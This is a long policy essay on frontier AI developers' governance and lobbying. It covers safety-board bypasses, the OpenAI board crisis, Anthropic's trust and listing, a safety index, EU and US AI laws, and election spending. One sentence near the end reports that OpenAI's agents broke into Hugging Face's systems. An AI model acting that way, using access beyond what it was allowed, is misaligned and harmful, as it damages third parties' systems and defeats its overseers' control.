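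OpenAI's models also went through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021 and which had to approve models above an agreed level of capability. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing with users in India without this approval. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that the board learned of the test through complaints that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later confirmed that it had, and said the board had approved the work afterwards.

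This is the best-documented case of a large company bypassing a safety body for a frontier model, and no case involving a smaller company is as well documented. But OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of the three.

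A formal review can also approve something harmful. An internal Meta document that became public in August 2025 allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta removed the passages after a journalist asked about them.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get an outside check on Google. When they sold the lab in 2014, Google agreed to create an ethics board for its technology. Google never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met only once. The founders then proposed making DeepMind partly independent, with a legal structure like a charity's. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

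Google refused to give DeepMind more independence. DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended, according to The Wall Street Journal, and a review council made up mainly of Google executives became responsible for ethical oversight. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet had written off a £1.1 billion debt that the lab could not repay.

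The refusal meant that Google's caution depended entirely on its executives. In 2021 Google was still keeping its conversational model from the public, so the refusal doesn't show that it was careless. But when its executives decided to accept more risk in December 2022, nobody outside the company's management had the power to object.

### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had the kind of power that DeepMind's founders wanted. Their non-profit board controlled the whole company, chose its own successors, and had a duty to benefit humanity instead of investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board.

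The decision by OpenAI's directors to remove Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale at risk. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

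In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter (2026) call directors like those who fired Sam Altman at OpenAI "self-appointed mission guardians", because they can override investors and answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can damage their own cause by doing too much, in addition to the risk most critics expect, which is that they give in to commercial pressure and do too little. After the firing, OpenAI nearly collapsed, Altman came back, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with it.

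Their only earlier example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever then gave the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Two failures are a small sample, and Fried had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes. But in both cases the guardians made a decision they could not enforce.

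Safety may not have been the main issue at OpenAI. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against the company, that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). The case is therefore weak evidence of how a board would act if it thought a model was dangerous, and better evidence that directors can't remove a chief executive whom the staff will follow to another company.

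Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable, because few other companies could have hired 700 AI researchers and engineers in a week and given them enough processors to continue their work. If several large developers can do this, the people who oversee an independent lab have less control over it, whatever authority its legal documents give them. A new large developer can therefore weaken a rival's safeguards without releasing a model of its own.

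In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. However, the foundation and the corporation had mostly the same directors at first, and Fried thinks the old conflict between mission and investors remains.

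### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's founders also tried to give outsiders power over the board. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special share that lets them choose directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, Anthropic regarded the trust as a modest experiment, and a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule it. The required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful.

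This provision made the trust hard to assess. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter see the provision as a sensible "kill switch" that protects investors from a repeat of OpenAI's crisis, though they accept that it makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

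The listing moved much of this power from investors to the founders. A new entity, Founder LLC, holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9%. Strategic partners hold a class of shares with almost no votes. Anthropic's founders now have voting control, as at Google and Meta, but seven people share it and the trust elects most of the board.

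NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders to agree, so outside investors can no longer do it alone and any one founder can block it. How much the shareholder requirement adds depends on whose votes count, because the founders already hold a majority on general matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights.

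The trustees' powers are also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss Dario Amodei but can replace directors who refuse to do so. That takes time, and the trustees would need to know that something was wrong. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, on the committee that nominates directors.

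The founders also have more to lose from delay. Each holds shares worth more than $20 billion, so if an unpopular safety decision lowered the share price by 10%, each would lose over $2 billion. Their pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity reduces this personal interest, though they may be just as reluctant to lose money meant for a good cause. Ordinary employees have made no such collective pledge, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much influence employees with shares can have.

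### When companies have held models back

Income from other businesses should make it easier for a developer to delay a model. Google could go a year without a new Gemini model and still collect tens of billions of dollars from search advertising every quarter. Anthropic has no comparable source of income. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 at $16 billion and its cloud liabilities at $750 billion, which is more than twenty years of sales at that rate. Its sales are growing fast, but a long pause would still be extremely expensive.

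Google held its models back only until a competitor threatened its main business. Anthropic has also held models back, but when it was under little pressure. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race, but it had no product on sale then and so no customers to lose. In April 2026 it held Mythos back from the public because the model could exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

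Stavros Gadinis, who studies corporate governance at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped to delay Mythos, but "this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack." Google also felt it was leading before ChatGPT. In these cases a comfortable lead explains caution better than the type of company does, though Anthropic's delay cost it less than a full pause would have because it was willing to sell Mythos to a few customers.

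Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at the independent labs OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one employee's view, though he had worked at both labs.

Fear of liability also hasn't clearly made one group more careful than the other. Families have sued both OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. Meta agreed to its $18 billion settlement years after the complaints began. The settlement is about 9% of one year's revenue, so the company could afford to repeat its mistakes.

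### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

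Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who worked on one of the race models described earlier. Each expert graded only the areas they knew, against a fixed standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades.

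| Company | Kind | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Large developer | C (2.01) | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | Large developer | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | D− (0.88) | D− | F | F | D |
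| Alibaba Cloud | Large developer | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | Large developer | F (0.65) | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Independent lab | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Independent lab | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D− |

The table omits the companies' grades for risk assessment and current harms. Almost all of the companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

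The five independent labs and the four large developers had similar average scores, 1.32 and 1.21. Independent labs took the top two places and the bottom two, so whether a company is independent predicts almost nothing about its score. Among the American leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Google and Meta, though Google was much closer to OpenAI than to Meta. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, fell from fourth place to seventh. For the first time, it also did not answer the survey, which makes it harder to tell whether its safety work declined or only its openness.

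The reviewers' criticisms don't favour either group. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, which judges the company's test results. They said Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

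Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot AI aren't in the index. Microsoft's absence is a serious gap for anyone trying to settle the argument of 2023. The institute chose companies mainly from Arena's ranking on 11 April 2026, before Microsoft presented its first reasoning model.

Mistral, in last place, told AFP that the assessment framework didn't suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The objection has some force for indicators such as monitoring, because a developer can't supervise a copy on somebody else's computer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and got no answer.

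The index also rewards disclosure. The four companies that didn't return the survey have the four lowest scores. Secretive companies may well be careless, but the grades don't distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that does it quietly. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, measure their safety culture or see how well they protect their models from theft. Two of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's own activities: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute had organised, but two indicators are too few to change the ranking much.

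### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Anthropic was criticised despite ranking first in the index. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches and campaigns on AI risk, published the MisAnthropic Statement. It announced the statement under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it.

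At least 80 prominent people had signed by publication, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories want AI development to slow down, but another, Guillaume Verdon, is a well-known advocate of speeding it up. A few had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

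The main evidence for the charge is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the company's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Tegmark, who also signed, accused Anthropic of boasting about this to investors in private. Anthropic made the same boast in its public prospectus, which supports his point about racing but weakens the suggestion of secrecy. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement criticises the company's conduct and isn't based on any technical test of its models.

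Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had answered similar accusations in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the costly decisions that Amodei cited, including strict filters on biology questions, the Mythos delay, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

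Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had serious drawbacks, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them. He thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available companies but is still not careful enough. These two judgements are compatible because the index compares Anthropic with its competitors, while the signatories compare it with the danger Anthropic itself describes.

At the listing ceremony, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. This promise goes further than Anthropic's written policy, in which both promises to delay depend on its competitors. If Amodei broke the broader promise, the trustees could replace enough directors to remove him, but ordinary shareholders could not, and many would have little reason to try.

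## How developers have acted on proposed AI laws

In 2023 Habryka expected regulation to become harder once Microsoft and Google had committed to AI, while a commenter thought that very large companies might welcome costly rules. Legislators in Brussels, California, New York and Washington have since drafted rules for frontier developers. The largest companies opposed or tried to soften most of them. Several became law anyway, usually in a milder form than their sponsors wanted.

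### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before most people had heard of large language models. Its strictest duties covered "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. This approach suited general-purpose models poorly, because customers can use them for almost anything. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of these models, regardless of how customers used them.

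Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU AI Act and wanted the rules to cover applications instead, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against this part of the Act but avoided opposing it publicly, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post that draws on AI Lab Watch's records and is very critical of the companies. Microsoft and OpenAI were calling for licences in Washington at about the same time.

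Much smaller companies came closest to removing the duties. According to the post, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha persuaded France and Germany to oppose them. In November 2023, when Mistral was seven months old, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. This episode is the best evidence for Habryka's worry about a growing number of actors, but it involves a start-up with a sympathetic government rather than a large developer like Microsoft.

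The negotiators compromised that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright law. Developers of the largest models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for serious risks and reduce them. These duties took effect in August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

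Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the European Commission that gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Most of the companies that had lobbied against the Act's duties therefore accepted them once they were law, probably because the same law bound their rivals.

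### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have made developers more directly responsible for disasters. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required them to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and to take reasonable care to avoid them. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such a harm. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment excluded those costing less than $100 million to train.

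Few start-ups could have reached that threshold, so the bill would have given large companies little opportunity to burden small rivals. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta registered "Concerns". OpenAI and trade groups representing the major developers also opposed the bill. Several venture capital firms campaigned against it, which put the large companies on the same side as investors who had accused them in 2023 of wanting regulation.

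Elon Musk endorsed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

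Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise SB 1047's threshold. The bill would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same autumn that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The two propose rules for companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year, and count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Such a law suits an industry of a few large developers, because another developer would only add one company to the list. This supports the view that large companies are easier to regulate, if legislators can pass the law.

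Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the new liability. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to a minute and a half of Alphabet's revenue. A company can still weaken its framework, as many have done, if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

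Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI opposed it and asked California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal testing agreement instead. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), several state bills moved from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The companies that fought SB 1047 didn't prevent a law, but they probably helped make it weaker. According to the post on company advocacy, SB 53 does too little to matter much, though experts its writer trusts are more optimistic.

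### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state assembly, wanted to bar developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Trade groups opposed the act on behalf of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the companies did not have to argue against it in public. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it.

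Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban on risky releases and brought the text close to California's. By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act, while asking for a national law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

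| Law or proposal | Developers that supported or accepted it | Developers that opposed it or sought to weaken it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Few before they passed | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral | In effect since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI; xAI in part | Meta | Published July 2025 |
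| California SB 1047 | xAI's Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic; Meta, after it passed | OpenAI | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, after changes | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, through trade groups | Signed December 2025 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Google, Meta, OpenAI; Amazon and Microsoft, through lobbyists | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |

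A company's size doesn't reliably predict whether it supports AI laws. OpenAI, an independent lab, joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047 and criticized SB 53 more harshly than Meta did. Anthropic was the most consistent supporter, but it too mostly backed laws that required disclosure.

### Attempts to override the states

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Minkin found in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, though this covered many subjects besides the ban. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

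The White House then took up the cause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy and his March 2026 legislative recommendations, both meant to remove rules that could slow America in its competition with China. States continued to pass AI laws despite these efforts.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a compromise in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits, with civil penalties for failures, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, for three years. Brad Carson, co-founder of the campaign group Public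 First, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling".

LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan said the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support the draft. A rapid advance in capabilities thus helped produce a bill, which fits Christiano's 2023 point that an early "wakeup" could be useful.

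### Executive action in June 2026

In early June, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic could restore them on 1 July. Congress designed export controls to govern foreign access to sensitive technology, not to decide which AI models Americans may use.

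The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the two interventions together a de facto licensing scheme. The interventions show that the US government can restrain a leading developer within days, regardless of how many other developers there are. But officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently and published no standard that a third company could have followed, so the interventions did not create a common rule.

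### Three bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow". According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan then revised the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

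Two stronger proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organisations but would require approval before an advanced model is released.

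The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would revive, in a different form, the liability that California dropped after 2024. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time given the pace that developers now report. None of the three proposals was law by early December.

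OpenAI's position has changed most. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER bill's mandatory independent audits but not the entire bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 53, which required less of developers.

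Anthropic backed both stronger and weaker regulation within weeks. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. The draft required outside audits but let auditors certify themselves, so they could have competed by being lenient, as vehicle inspectors did in Chile. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal court's approval to block a model, and the court would have had to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft would also have overridden state frontier laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

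Anthropic had reason to fear officials with wide powers, because the Commerce Department had removed its models from the market in June. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline that went much further. It included independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators with "employee-like access", and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline as more detailed than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The outline is closer to the SAFE AI Act on testing and blocking than to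 Anthropic's October draft.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have committed themselves less clearly, and they had only a few days to respond to MONITOR and SAFE. Their earlier positions suggest where they might object. MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Microsoft backed in 2023, so Microsoft's response will show how serious that support was. Google argued that year against a new agency, and all three bills would create one. It has since asked for federal rules in place of state ones, but none of the bills would fully replace state rules. Meta supported overriding state laws and refused Europe's code, so it would have to change its position the most to support any of the bills.

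Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. These measures are also the closest to what the leading companies say they already do. Licences, liability and limits on speed would require more of them.

### Spending on lobbying

American companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government. The table gives the figures for the first half of 2026 from Tech Oversight Project's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). It includes Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, for comparison.

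| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Between April and June, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about four and a half times as much on lobbying as Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including children's safety, competition law and taxes, so they overstate spending on AI laws. Totals also vary by source. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports $2.9 million for Google in the first quarter, well below the figure in the table.

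Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Anthropic's spending was almost six times the $360,000 it reported for the first quarter of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) puts the three companies' total at $7.5 million, which is more than the sum of their filings. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods.

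Independent labs spend heavily on lobbying relative to their sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.6 million on lobbying, or about 22 cents per $1,000 of its $16 billion in sales. Alphabet spent $9.4 million, or about 5 cents per $1,000 of its roughly $200 billion in sales. A company whose whole business depends on AI laws has good reason to spend a larger share of its income on influencing them.

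According to Raw Story, Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying in 2025, 2% less than in 2024, even though 2025 was the year it began to release its own large language models. This counts against the simple argument that companies lobby more as they develop more AI. Alphabet's spending rose by 12% to $16.6 million. These changes are small enough to suggest that the companies' commitment to AI changed what they lobbied on more than how much they spent.

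### Money for elections

Developers and their investors also funded campaigns in the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. It has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

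On the other side, Public First supports stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its gift from being spent on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Carson's objection to overriding state laws therefore came from a group that Anthropic had helped to fund, a few months before Anthropic circulated a bill that would override them.

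Meta put $65 million into four super PACs and later got $25 million back, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than either AI network did, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI laws.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In the general election, both networks largely avoided contested races, which Sledge calculates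 received only 5% of their direct spending.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats and would probably have won without its help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act.

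The two networks disagreed about how strict the law should be, but AI developers and investors paid for much of both campaigns. Voters who wanted to stop AI development and legislators who wanted to ban superintelligence had no backer of similar size.

### Concentration and lobbying

In *Political Power and Market Power*, the economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti studied whether companies lobby more when fewer of them share a market. They matched American mergers between 1999 and 2017 with lobbying reports and campaign contributions. They treated companies that eventually merged as one company from the start, so that combining two budgets would not count as an increase. Lobbying rose after mergers, but the evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker.

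This is consistent with Olson's reasoning that a company with a larger share of an industry gains more from a favourable law. It also complicates Armstrong and colleagues' recommendation, from the race models, that AI teams merge so that fewer would race. A merged company would probably lobby more than its parts had, and might lobby against the rules that would keep the race safe.

In a study of trade policy, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that companies in more competitive industries tended to lobby together through trade associations, while those in concentrated industries tended to lobby alone. The campaign against the RAISE Act fits the pattern for competitive industries. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* that few companies lobby and that those that start seldom stop, which they explain partly by the cost of getting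 started. If AI developers behave the same way, Anthropic and OpenAI will keep the lobbying operations they have just built, whatever happens to the current bills.

All three studies describe averages across industries where companies usually want similar things from government. AI developers have funded opposing campaigns, so their total spending doesn't measure the strength of the opposition to regulation.

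### Number, size and speed in the record

The same developers dealt with lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and the US Congress during the same years. The EU and both states passed laws, but Congress had passed none of the federal bills by December 2026. The number and size of the developers can't explain the difference, because they were the same everywhere. Each legislature's rules and its members' politics are a better explanation. Having more large developers might still have weakened all of these laws, but no government regulated a smaller group that could serve as a comparison.

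Other influences on AI laws were changing too. By the midterms, two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in September the sponsors of a bill on AI agents cited the incident, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The White House, however, used rivalry with China as an argument against state laws.

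The companies weren't always the main obstacle to regulation. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trump dismissed their appeals and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN also reports that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. By the end of that month, the White House had chosen a voluntary accord with the companies instead of legislation.

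Having several developers helped legislators when one of them supported a bill. Anthropic's support for SB 53 made it harder for OpenAI to argue that a frontier developer could not operate under the law, and OpenAI's support for audits in 2026 made it harder to argue the same about FRONTIER. But a larger and more varied group of developers is also more likely to include one that will fight a bill, as Mistral did in Europe.

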